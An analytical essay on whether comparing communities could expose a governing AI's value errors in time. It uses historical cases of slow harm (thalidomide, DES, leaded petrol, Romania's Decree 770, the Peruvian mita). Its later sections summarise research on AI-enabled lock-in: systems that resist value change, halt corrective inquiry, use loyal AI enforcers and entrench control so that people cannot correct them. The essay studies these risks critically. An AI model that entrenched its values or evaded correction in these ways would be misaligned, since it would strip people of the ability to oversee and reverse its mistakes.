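# Slow and irreversible harms: can comparing communities reveal a governing AI's mistakes in time?

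## How would comparing communities check a governing AI, and why does timing matter?

A governing AI is an AI system with lasting authority over the policies that shape how people live, such as how they school their children or settle disputes. No AI governs a society today, and the nearest example so far is mostly a title. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a digital avatar named Diella as minister for artificial intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement. According to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security studies institute, Albania was the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet. Kayser-Bril reported in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that two weeks later Diella was not really part of the government. Under a decree of 19 September, Rama himself took responsibility for the system.

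People who gave an AI real authority would want some protection against its mistakes. One possible safeguard is to let communities live under different policies and compare how they fare. Nobody has tried this with a governing AI, so the evidence on whether it could work has to come from other fields, mainly medicine, public policy and the study of how societies change.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

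Suppose a governing AI moves the start of the school day back by an hour because it expects exam results to improve, but they get worse. The AI has made a factual error, and the failed prediction shows up in its own data.

Now suppose the same AI counts the absence of conflict among the most important goods in life. It gives every child a digital companion that heads off quarrels before they start. Quarrels become rarer, as predicted, but the children grow up without ever having settled one themselves, and as adults they can't run a town council without the companion's help. The AI's predictions may all have been correct, and it may even have foreseen this outcome and considered it acceptable for the sake of calm. This is a value error, a mistake about what is good or worth pursuing.

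An AI can miss errors in its own values because it judges its policies by the same standard it used to choose them. More data won't fix this, and better forecasting only helps it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently. Complaints may not help much either, since an AI that ranks calm above self-reliance can treat a complaint as one more conflict to smooth over.

People have a version of the same problem. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that most people are satisfied with the prevailing ways, because they made them what they are, and so cannot see why anyone should need others. People who grew up with the digital companions would be in that position, and might sincerely report that nothing was missing.

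For the safeguard to be useful, a value "error" can be a policy that the AI would have kept but that people would reject once they had seen how it and its alternatives turn out. This doesn't assume that there are facts about what is good, which some philosophers deny.

### What a comparison measures

A policy's effect on a community is the difference between how the community fares with the policy and how it would have fared without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so a comparison group of communities that have not adopted the policy stands in for it.

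Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. A town adopts the companions, and over some years the share of adults who take part in running a local club or council falls from 40 to 30 percent. In similar towns without companions it falls from 38 to 35 percent. The first town lost 10 points, but 3 of those points went missing everywhere, so the estimate of the policy's effect is a loss of 7:

(change in the adopting town) − (change in the comparison towns) = (−10) − (−3) = −7 points

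The subtraction works only if, without the policy, the adopting town would have changed about as much as the others did. If its largest employer also closed during those years, the 7 points combine the effects of the policy and the closure. Statisticians call the closure a confounding variable. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen make this criticism of the popular view of the American states as policy laboratories. They argue that when each state legislates for its own reasons, the result is a haphazard patchwork, far less rigorous than some centrally designed experiments. Their main example of such an experiment is the soil conservation programme that the United States federal government began after the great dust storms. The programme tested farming methods at research stations and varied its methods by region.

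To check an AI's values this way, someone other than the AI must also choose what to measure and decide whether a difference counts as a harm. A seven-point fall in the share of people who run their own affairs is a loss by one standard and a gain in efficiency by another. If the AI made these choices, it would build its own mistake into the comparison.

Comparing communities also works only if at least one of them has not made the mistake. If one AI governs them all by the same values, they may share its error even if they differ in many details. For example, if the towns all have companions of different brands but each loses the same 10 points, the difference between their losses is zero, so the comparison shows no harm.

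### Mill, Brandeis and Nozick on social experiments

The idea that societies should learn from differences in how people live is much older than AI, and its best-known defenders attached conditions that are directly relevant to timing.

Mill argued that as long as people are imperfect, it is useful for them to hold different opinions and to try "different experiments of living", so that practice can show what each way of life is worth. He thought only a few people would come up with anything that improved on established practice if others copied it. He also limited the freedom to experiment to conduct that does not injure others and that people undertake at their own risk.

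Mill's more useful point for detecting value errors is that people generally first notice the imperfection of their own type when they see how someone else differs from them. Someone raised with a digital companion may feel no lack until she meets a neighbour who can win over a room of angry people without one.

Mill also saw how a society could lose this. He noted that custom in his day allowed change "provided all change together", but a society that changes in this way has nothing left to compare itself with. He thought resistance to uniformity could succeed only in the early stages, because people who go for some time without seeing diversity soon become unable to conceive of it. *On Liberty* therefore already contains a deadline, though Mill didn't say how many years it allows.

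The American version comes from a dispute over a 1925 Oklahoma law that treated making ice for sale as a public utility and let a state commission refuse a licence where a locality didn't need another plant. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court barred its enforcement, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Stone, dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). He wrote that one advantage of a federal system is that a single bold state, with its citizens' consent, can act as a "laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

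Brandeis was not confident that such experiments would turn out well. During the Depression, some businessmen wanted to require similar licences before anyone put new capital into an industry with spare capacity. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether this larger plan was sound, and that the remedy might prove worse than the disease. He called the economic and social sciences "largely uncharted seas" and human judgment fallible at best. He based his case for experimenting on that ignorance and on the record of trial and error in the physical sciences.

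The ice business was a favorable case for Brandeis's argument, for reasons that appear in his dissent. Problems came to light quickly because customers complained about prices and short weights, and for some years before 1925 the commission set aside one day a week to hear complaints. The state could also reverse its policy, since the commission had the power to end a licensed monopoly whenever the public interest required it. And the risk stayed inside Oklahoma. A policy that alters how a generation grows up may have none of these features. Later writers usually quote only his sentence about a state serving as a laboratory, which doesn't show how much his argument depends on these features. Wiseman and Owen suspect that Brandeis was not picturing anything like a scientific experiment.

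The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its most general form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a framework in which people found, join and leave whatever kinds of communities they like. Some communities survive the difficulties they run into, and others don't. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* likens this filtering to the trial and error that Karl Popper saw in science. Nozick did not think one kind of community was best for everybody, but he claimed that even if one were, the framework would be the best way to find it. He also had a political purpose. The philosopher Bader reads the framework as an independent argument, free of moral considerations, for a minimal state, but a reader can accept the point about learning without accepting that conclusion.

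Nozick argued that nobody can program a filter in advance to reject all and only the communities that deserve rejection, so people need room to judge particular cases as they come up. He added that this does not by itself show that each person should judge for himself. But it is a reason not to leave the judgment to fixed rules, and an AI that applied one mistaken standard to every community would be that kind of preprogrammed filter.

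In Nozick's scheme, people leaving a community signals that something is wrong with it. Essential Scholars (2023) describes the scheme's attraction as members' freedom to abandon a community that turns out not to benefit them. But Nozick conceded that it is fairer to tell someone "don't join" than "leave". A person who has spent decades in a place, with friends and roots there, finds it hard to go when the place changes. His remedy was a contract entitling members to compensation if their community departs from the agreed terms. That might pay for the move, but it would not give back the decades. He also allowed that if nearly everyone preferred one kind of community, there might be no workable alternative to move to, and the dissenter would have to conform. Departures could then no longer reveal a community's mistakes, because nobody could leave.

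### The timing condition

What was easy about ice and hard about leaving a lifelong home comes down to a few stretches of time. Three of them run one after another from the day a community adopts a policy:

- Latency is the time from adoption to the start of measurable harm.
- Detection delay is the further time that people need to tell the harm from ordinary differences between communities.
- Response time is the time from detecting the harm to actually ending the policy.

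Against these stands the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can stop or repair the harm. One way to reach it is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. Comparison gives a usable warning only if

latency + detection delay + response time < time from adoption to the point of no return

and only if a comparison group survives until detection, that is, for at least the latency plus the detection delay. The second requirement can fail through policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one community to others.

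People can shorten the detection delay with better measurement and the response time with better institutions, but the latency depends mostly on the harm itself. If the point of no return arrives before the harm becomes measurable, the condition fails no matter how well people monitor or how quickly they respond.

Two policies from the same imaginary federation of twelve towns illustrate the condition. In the first, the AI gives no weight to companionship, so it counts a half-empty evening bus as pure waste and cancels the evening service in one town. In the second, it introduces the digital companions for newborn children in one town, and early reports of calm households are so good that the other eleven towns adopt them within two years. All the figures are invented.

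| | Evening buses cancelled | Digital companions for children |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 1 month, until attendance at evening clubs drops | 20 years, until the children are adults |
| Detection delay | 3 months | 8 years |
| Response time | 2 months | 5 years |
| Total | 6 months | 33 years |
| Point of no return | 5 years, when the town sells the bus depot | 25 years, when too few people still know how to raise a child without a companion |
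| Comparison group | Eleven towns keep their buses | Gone after 2 years |

The bus case meets the condition with years to spare. The harm is local, the other towns show what normal attendance looks like, and people can go back to their clubs once the buses run again. The AI still makes the value error of giving no weight to company, but the policy that error produced is gone, and the town has learned something about the AI.

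The companions fail both conditions. Even if the eleven towns had refused them and stayed available for comparison, the total would still be 33 years, over the limit of 25. Halving both the detection delay and the response time would only reduce it to 26.5 years.

Suppose instead that the point of no return came after 50 years, well beyond the 33 years needed, but that the other eleven towns still took up the companions within two years. The harm would appear in the first town in year 20 and in the rest by year 22, so any gap between them would close within two years, while detection takes eight. All twelve towns would then have the same trouble running their own affairs, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

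## How long can a harmful choice take to show its effects?

The 20-year delay in the digital companions example is invented, but real harms have taken that long or longer to appear. Some drug injuries are visible at birth, about eight months after the dose, while a colonial labour draft that ended in 1812 still seems to make families in southern Peru poorer. These delays have several causes, and better measurement shortens only some of them.

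### Biological lag: thalidomide and DES

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide as Contergan in October 1957. By 1959 about a million people in Germany were taking it every day, according to Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, and some German states allowed its sale without a prescription. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harms an embryo only during a short window, which *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts at days 20 to 36 after fertilisation. The typical injury, severely shortened arms or legs, is obvious at birth.

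The first baby affected by thalidomide was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug was on the market, but nobody established the cause until 1961. Two doctors on opposite sides of the world then did so within months of each other. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered two babies three weeks apart who both died of bowel damage. He had seen nothing so severe in seven years of deliveries, according to EDSITEment, an American education site. After a third such birth, he went through the mothers' records and found that thalidomide was the only likely cause they shared. His letter to *The Lancet*, which *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* reproduces, reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5 percent of babies in general.

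In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz got his clue from a mother whose hands and feet had tingled while she was taking thalidomide, according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. Sydney University Press reports that he found 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the limb defect had taken it in early pregnancy. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that the new type of malformation affected 0.17 percent of Hamburg's newborns, while other malformations had not become more common. If doctors had simply started reporting birth defects more carefully, the numbers for all kinds should have risen.

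Lenz first suspected the drug on 11 November 1961 and telephoned the manufacturer on the 16th. Ten days later the drug was off the West German market. For the timing condition, the latency was about eight months, the detection delay nearly five years and the response time about two weeks. The response took longer in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan, which allowed sales for several more months. Vargesson estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects and thinks nobody will ever know how many women took the drug.

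Comparing countries would also have pointed to thalidomide. Canada had more than 150 cases and the United States almost none, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted the drug's safety and did not approve it. But doctors actually found the link by questioning individual mothers. A defect that affects one newborn in 600 is easy to miss in any one clinic, and the long delay in detecting the harm was due more to scattered cases than to the time the harm took to appear.

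Diethylstilbestrol (DES) also did its damage before birth, but the damage stayed hidden for much longer. Doctors gave this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women in the 1950s and 1960s to prevent miscarriages. It didn't work. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues published a trial at the University of Chicago in which women on DES did no better than women on a placebo. Even with a good comparison group, the trial could not have revealed a cancer risk to the daughters, who were still babies and toddlers.

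The first sign came between 1966 and 1969, when the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst treated young women with vaginal cancer at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital had never recorded that cancer in a woman under 50, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. The patients' mothers told Herbst they had taken DES. He and two colleagues, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer, then matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. The three doctors published this in 1971, and the FDA acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year. By then, between five and ten million pregnant women worldwide had taken it.

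*The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) reports that about one exposed daughter in a thousand developed the cancer, and that most patients were between 14 and 22 when they were diagnosed. Doctors noticed so small a risk only because the disease was extremely rare in young women. Herbst and his colleagues also looked at the records of another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 pregnant women with DES, and found one case. About half of those women would have had daughters, so at a risk of one in a thousand, even one case was more than expected. If DES had raised the rate of a common illness by the same amount, eight extra patients would probably have alarmed nobody.

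More exposed communities would have made the link to DES more certain, but the daughters would still have taken 14 years to reach the ages of highest risk. The harm also outlasted the prescriptions, since a girl born in 1971 passed through those ages between 1985 and 1993. Thalidomide cases fell much sooner after the drug was withdrawn. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* dates the sharp fall in Germany to eight or nine months after the withdrawal, when the last exposed pregnancies had ended.

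### Slow accumulation: leaded petrol

An early comparison of workers failed to reveal the harm from leaded petrol. The fuel, which contained a lead compound to stop engines from knocking, went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the additive. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, whose investigators examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom worked with leaded petrol. They found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel, and in January 1926 the committee concluded that it had no good grounds for recommending a ban.

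The men had worked with the fuel for only a short time, and the investigators looked for the recognised symptoms of lead poisoning in adults. They didn't test whether children learned a little less well. The committee did warn that longer experience might reveal less obvious chronic diseases, and asked for further research. For about the next four decades, scientists paid by the lead industry did most of that research.

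Good evidence that ordinary levels of lead exposure harm children came only in 1979. Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns, because teeth store a record of past lead exposure. Children with high lead levels scored about 4.5 points lower on intelligence tests than children with low levels, after the researchers allowed for differences in family background.

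That was 56 years after the first sale, but latency explains only several of those years, because the children in Needleman's study already showed the effect in their first years of school. The whole population's exposure built up slowly. Lead stays in soil and bone for decades, and the amount in the air rose with the number of cars, so there was no sudden jump to investigate. The comparison group also disappeared. Needleman could compare children with more lead and children with less, but hardly any American child had none. To find out what a human body looks like without industrial lead, the geochemist Clair Patterson and two colleagues measured the bones of Peruvians who had died some 1,600 years earlier.

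Exposure to lead fell quickly once countries acted. Average lead levels in Americans' blood dropped by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980 as refineries used less lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Ending the use of leaded petrol took much longer. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

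### A new generation: Decree 770

Some policies mainly affect people who are still children, or not yet born, when the policy begins. In October 1966, Romania's communist government under Nicolae Ceaușescu issued Decree 770 to increase the population. The decree banned abortion except in narrow cases, such as for women over 45 or women who already had four children. Abortion had been the main method of birth control, and births nearly doubled in 1967.

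One harm came quickly, as women turned to illegal abortions. By common estimates, about 10,000 of them died from these before the decree was repealed in December 1989. The effect on the children's adult lives took a generation to measure because they first had to grow up. The decree also applied everywhere in Romania, so there was no Romanian town under the old rules to compare with.

In *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (2006), the economist Cristian Pop-Eleches compared people born shortly before Romania's 1966 abortion ban began to affect births with people born shortly after. He used census data from 1992, when both groups were in their mid-twenties. After he accounted for family background, the group born later had done worse in school and at work. Without that adjustment, the later group had gone further in school and had better jobs, because educated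 women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions before the ban, and a larger share of babies were born to them after it.

After 25 years, the simple comparison would have led to the opposite of the correct conclusion. When effects take a long time to appear, a population can change in other ways in the meantime, and here the policy itself had changed who was having children. The digital companions could create the same problem. If parents who dislike them move away, after 20 years the towns would differ in their families as well as their companions.

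### An effect that outlasts its cause: the Peruvian mita

The mita was a forced labour system under Spanish rule. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required communities inside a fixed area of what are now Peru and Bolivia to send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities just outside the boundary did not have to send workers.

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared Peruvian districts close to either side of the mita boundary. She reasoned that nearby places should be alike in most respects, except that those on one side had to supply miners. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25 percent less, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. Other economists have questioned how far statistical methods can support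 such claims about the distant past.

Dell traces the mita's lasting effects to land ownership and roads. Spain limited the growth of large estates inside the mita area because their owners would have competed with the state for workers. Estate owners outside the area also exploited their labourers, but they had the influence to get roads built. The mita districts ended up with fewer roads and less schooling, and their people are still more likely to live by subsistence farming.

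The men in the mines suffered straight away, and everyone involved knew it, so the harm did not take centuries to appear. It did take centuries to establish that the damage had outlasted the policy. By then it persisted through land ownership and missing roads, which repealing the labour draft would not have fixed. If a governing AI cancelled a mistaken policy, much of the policy's effect might likewise remain. The case is also somewhat encouraging, because a comparison group can remain useful for centuries if a boundary stays on record and the communities on either side stay distinct.

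### Waiting for bad customs to die out

Under Nozick's framework, bad arrangements disappear without anyone having to measure anything, because communities that can't cope fail. Anthropologists have studied a harsher version of this process, which they call cultural group selection, in which better customs spread because groups that have them outlast groups with worse ones. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tried to estimate how fast this happens, using records from New Guinea.

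Soltis and his co-authors used ethnographers' accounts of how often clans in New Guinea ceased to exist, typically after losing a war. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18 percent of clans among the Mae Enga people disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the New Guinean groups in the data, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10 percent. From these rates, Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a single beneficial custom would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a population of groups.

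A simplified calculation, which is not their own model, produces numbers of the same size. Suppose that clans with a good custom never disappear, that a share *e* of the clans without it disappear each generation, and that the surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. Then the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by the same factor every generation:

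new ratio = old ratio ÷ (1 − *e*)

Going from 10 percent of clans to 90 percent means raising the ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. This takes ln 81 ÷ −ln(1 − *e*) generations. At the median rate of *e* = 16.7 percent, that is 24 generations, or about 600 years. It would take about 1,040 years at 10 percent, about 290 years at the highest recorded rate, and nearly 7,000 years at the lowest.

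The estimate has drawn several objections. Turchin thinks clans are the wrong unit. Clans within one people fight each other constantly, but whole peoples with their own language rarely vanish, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Since clans of the same people presumably share most of their customs, replacing one clan with another may change very little. If he is right, selection between whole cultures is much slower than the estimate implies.

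A second weakness is that the calculation assumes groups survived because of their customs. Richerson and Boyd, who worked on the calculation, acknowledge with Joseph Henrich in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002) that the New Guinea records contain little information on which customs the fighting might have favoured. They also point out that most members of a defeated clan survive and join other clans. This could blur the differences between groups, although they argue that newcomers who conform to local ways keep those differences intact. They prefer the example of the Nuer of southern Sudan, who expanded rapidly at the expense of their Dinka neighbours in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Marriage payments helped the Nuer hold together larger tribes than the Dinka did.

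Other critics say that good customs can spread without any group dying out, because people copy successful neighbours or move in with them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* questions whether this counts as selection between groups, since individuals are making the choices. Copying can be much faster than conquest, but it is less reliable for slow harms because people copy the results they can see. In 1955, a neighbour could see that a woman who took DES had a healthy baby girl, but not that the drug had raised the girl's risk of cancer later in life.

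The figure of 500 to 1,000 years is a rough guide to one mechanism, and it measures how long a benefit takes to spread, not how long a harm stays hidden. Even so, it suggests that a federation could wait centuries if it relied on failing communities to disappear and measured nothing. The economist Robin Hanson worries that the modern world has too few separate cultures left for even that slow process to work.

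### Harms that people saw and did not count

The remaining cause of delay is that a government may not see the effects of its choice as harm. Widukind Lenz's father, Fritz Lenz, was a professor of racial hygiene who recommended sterilising people he considered unfit. Whonamedit reports that he believed about 30 percent of the population had no right to reproduce. Many governments of the time acted on similar ideas. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people under laws in force from 1935 to 1975, many after officials pressed them to consent, and began paying compensation only in 1999.

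A woman who did not want to be sterilised suffered the harm on the day of the operation, and she could have said so. Officials could also have compared Sweden with Britain all along, since Britain's Parliament had refused to legalise such operations in 1931. Better statistics would not have helped much, because officials who thought the state should decide who had children could compare the two countries and conclude that Sweden was ahead.

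This delay is the one most like what a value error in a governing AI would cause. In Sweden it lasted most of a lifetime. Swedes changed their minds partly because journalists and victims could argue from standards that the officials of the 1930s had not held. This kind of delay has no natural limit, and if an AI had taught everyone its own standards from childhood, there might be few people left to make such an argument.

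The table measures latency from a person's first exposure to the policy or product.

| Case | Latency | What revealed the harm | What could still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About 8 months | Two doctors who questioned mothers, nearly 5 years after the first affected birth | New cases fell sharply within 9 months of withdrawal; the children's injuries were permanent |
| DES | Mostly 14 to 22 years | A cluster of a cancer almost unknown in young women, then a comparison of 8 patients with 32 others | Prescriptions stopped; doctors could only monitor the daughters already exposed |
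| Leaded petrol | Several years for one child; 56 years from first sale to good evidence | Lead in milk teeth, compared with test scores | Blood lead fell quickly; adults did not get back what they had lost as children |
| Decree 770 | Short for women's deaths; about 25 years for the children's adult lives | Records of maternal deaths; a comparison of people born before and after the ban took effect | Maternal deaths fell by about half in the year after repeal; the children had already grown up |
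| Peruvian mita | None for the miners; nearly 200 years after abolition to document the lasting poverty | A comparison of districts on either side of the old boundary | Governments can still build roads and schools; nobody can repay the generations in between |
| Sterilisation in Sweden | None | A change in moral standards | Compensation for survivors, but rarely their fertility |

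## What makes an error impossible to undo?

Ending a policy does not necessarily repair its damage. Sweden stopped sterilising people under its old laws in 1975, but it could not restore most of those people's fertility. In other cases the damage might be repairable, but people cannot or will not end the policy. Errors become permanent in at least five ways, and in some of them a warning from another community can still help.

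### Five ways to lose the way back

In the simplest case, an error can't be undone because it destroyed something that can't be replaced. From 1888 to 1909 the government of Tasmania paid hunters a bounty for killing thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for taking sheep. It gave the species legal protection in July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo two months later. The government could have changed its policy at any time, but it did so only when almost no thylacines were left.

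A community can lose skills and knowledge while keeping everything else it needs to use them. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors did not know how to build kayaks. They went without kayaks for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skill.

An institution can survive after people stop wanting it if those who gain from it can veto changes to it. The United States Constitution gives every state two senators, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote without that state's consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, therefore has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Americans who think this is a mistake can campaign against it, but they can't correct it without Wyoming's consent.

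People can also lose the power to change course. Romanians could not vote Ceaușescu out, but his government depended on soldiers. In December 1989 the army changed sides, and the new leaders repealed Decree 770 within days. A government with AI soldiers might not have this weakness, because protesters might be unable to win those soldiers over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that it would be much easier for a regime to make AI supporters permanently loyal than human ones.

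In that situation, people might recognise a value error and still be unable to correct it. People can never list everything they care about, so the goals they give an AI will leave something out. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system, built in 2026, that gives too little weight to the interests of digital minds. By 2050 people see that this was wrong, but the system is too entrenched to modify.

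Finally, a policy can change people's values so that they endorse the error. For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, although they knew the pain from their own childhoods. They admired small feet and wanted their daughters to marry well. The custom lasted so long because the people who could best describe its harm also continued it. Around 1900, reformers made headway partly by pointing out that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet.

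### Asking people whom the policy shaped

Changed values also distort the comparison between communities. Suppose researchers ask adults in two towns to rate life in each town out of ten (the figures are invented). Adults who grew up with digital companions give their own town 8 and the town without companions 5, because they find open quarrels barbaric. Adults who grew up without companions give their own town 7 and the companion town 4, because they would hate to be so dependent. Surveys usually ask people only about their own town, so the companion town would come out ahead, 8 to 7. But the two groups used different standards, and the one-point gap doesn't show which town is better by either standard, since each group rates its own town three points higher than the other.

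Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing their measurements before anyone adopts the policy. For example, they could count how many adults are able to chair a difficult meeting, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels about meetings. But people would still disagree about what the count meant. Adults in the companion town might regard chairing meetings, like shoeing horses, as a skill people no longer need.

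People who approve of a policy that shaped them might be right. People who grew up with women voting mostly approve of it, and few people treat their approval as a sign of damage. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of giving AI fixed values, leaves open how to distinguish healthy development of values from drift or manipulation. Until someone answers that question, approval from people shaped by a policy is weak evidence for it and no evidence against it.

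The more strongly a policy shapes people, the weaker their approval is as evidence that the policy is harmless. If 95 percent would approve of a policy whether it was harmful or harmless, researchers can't use that approval to tell which it is. MacAskill describes an extreme case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks the subjects of a future AI-backed dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because their rulers would have designed them to. Such a regime wouldn't need to spy on its citizens, and an honest opinion poll wouldn't reveal a problem.

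### One community or all of them

The Polar Inuit got their kayaks back because other Inuit had kept theirs. Their loss was only locally irreversible, because they could not repair it themselves but somebody outside could. A loss is globally irreversible when nobody outside can repair it either.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives several examples of outsiders changing a society that seemed settled. One is the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were plainly richer and happier. Another is Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper notes that this kind of outside pressure would disappear in a highly unified world.

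| What makes the error permanent | If it affects one community | If it affects every community |
|---|---|---|
| Physical loss | Others can protect what they still have | Nobody has any left to protect |
| Lost skills and knowledge | Others can teach them again | People have to reinvent them, perhaps from old records |
| Entrenched institutions | Others can decline to copy them | Reform depends on the people who benefit |
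| Lost power to change course | Outsiders can take in people who escape, or intervene | Nobody outside is left to help |
| Changed values | Outsiders can see the error and argue against it | The error looks like ordinary life |

In the middle column, the safeguard works, but the town that first adopts a harmful policy may never recover. Only other communities can benefit from the lesson. In the right-hand column, people might understand exactly what went wrong, as in the example of the neglected digital minds, but no community could use the lesson.

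A local error can also become global later. MacAskill points out that one country could use AI to lock in its own values and only afterwards dominate the world. Other countries would have a warning while the problem was still local, but it would help only while they could still resist.

### How AI could make values last

No ruler has managed to make their arrangements last forever, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make something close to this technically feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think it would allow an institution to pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. They argue that such an institution could preserve the values, carry them out faithfully, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

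Writing preserves values badly because readers can't ask the people who wrote a text, such as the Bible, what they would have thought about a dilemma created by later technology. An AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with an institution's founders could answer such questions, and people could store that AI as data. Stored data picks up errors, but comparing several copies can correct them. Suppose each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among eleven copies about once in two billion. The errors have to be independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor can damage them all.

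The second step is to get something to act on the stored values. Human officials have desires of their own, and AI systems might have fewer. But using AI requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it yet, but they expect that an easier version would be enough here. The AI would only have to be about as capable as a human and have values close to the founders'. The institution could also check its AI with very slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any competitor that was less careful.

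Even a well-aligned AI has to keep learning, which might gradually change what it wants. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI whenever a new kind of question arose. It could give several copies information in different orders, compare their answers, and have unaltered copies supervise any system that had been running for a long time. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could stop them from considering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical inquiry, which might allow even an incoherent set of values to survive.

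This is the most worrying part of the scheme if the governing AI has a value error, because the arguments most likely to change its values would include any that exposed the error. A faithful copy of the original would not help either, because the original had the same error.

In the third step, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could survive local disasters by keeping copies of everything important around the world, and it could use nuclear power or stored energy if volcanic dust darkened the sky. AI systems loyal to the institution would outnumber its human opponents. The researchers estimate that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, and the price was likely to fall. A rich institution could therefore afford an AI to watch each person, though they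 doubt it would need to. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or settling space without permission.

The scheme depends on large assumptions. AGI has to exist, someone has to invest heavily in stability, and most of the world's economic and military powers have to agree to create and arm the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second step, since they can't show they have found every way an AI's values might drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate, because without growth or new technology it would face few situations that tested its values.

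They don't claim that any of this is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change, and perhaps most people would come to agree about what is good if they thought about it long enough. They also don't claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, or that it would always be bad, since a lasting guarantee of basic human rights would also be lock-in. But they suspect that values might become stable with much less effort than their scheme involves.

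### Lasting control without a decisive moment

A world constitution enforced by AI would be easy to notice, but MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that control could also become permanent gradually. He uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean any effect that could easily have gone another way but then lasts for a large part of civilisation's future.

MacAskill argues that rulers have lost control in the past because they died, could not choose the next generation's values and kept running into surprises. Advanced technology could remove all these limits. He imagines Stalin copying his personality into AI systems and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. People might also learn to edit their own preferences. Someone could choose to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying him, and would then have no wish to reverse the change. A civilisation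 that had already made nearly every possible discovery would no longer face upheavals from new inventions.

He doesn't think this requires a world government. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several societies could last indefinitely side by side. People could still compare them, but a society with permanently fixed values would have no use for the results.

A government can gain lasting control without a single decisive event, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose it can make itself fairly secure for 10 years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. Each period of security only has to be long enough to prepare the next one, so the government never needs the means to rule for ever.

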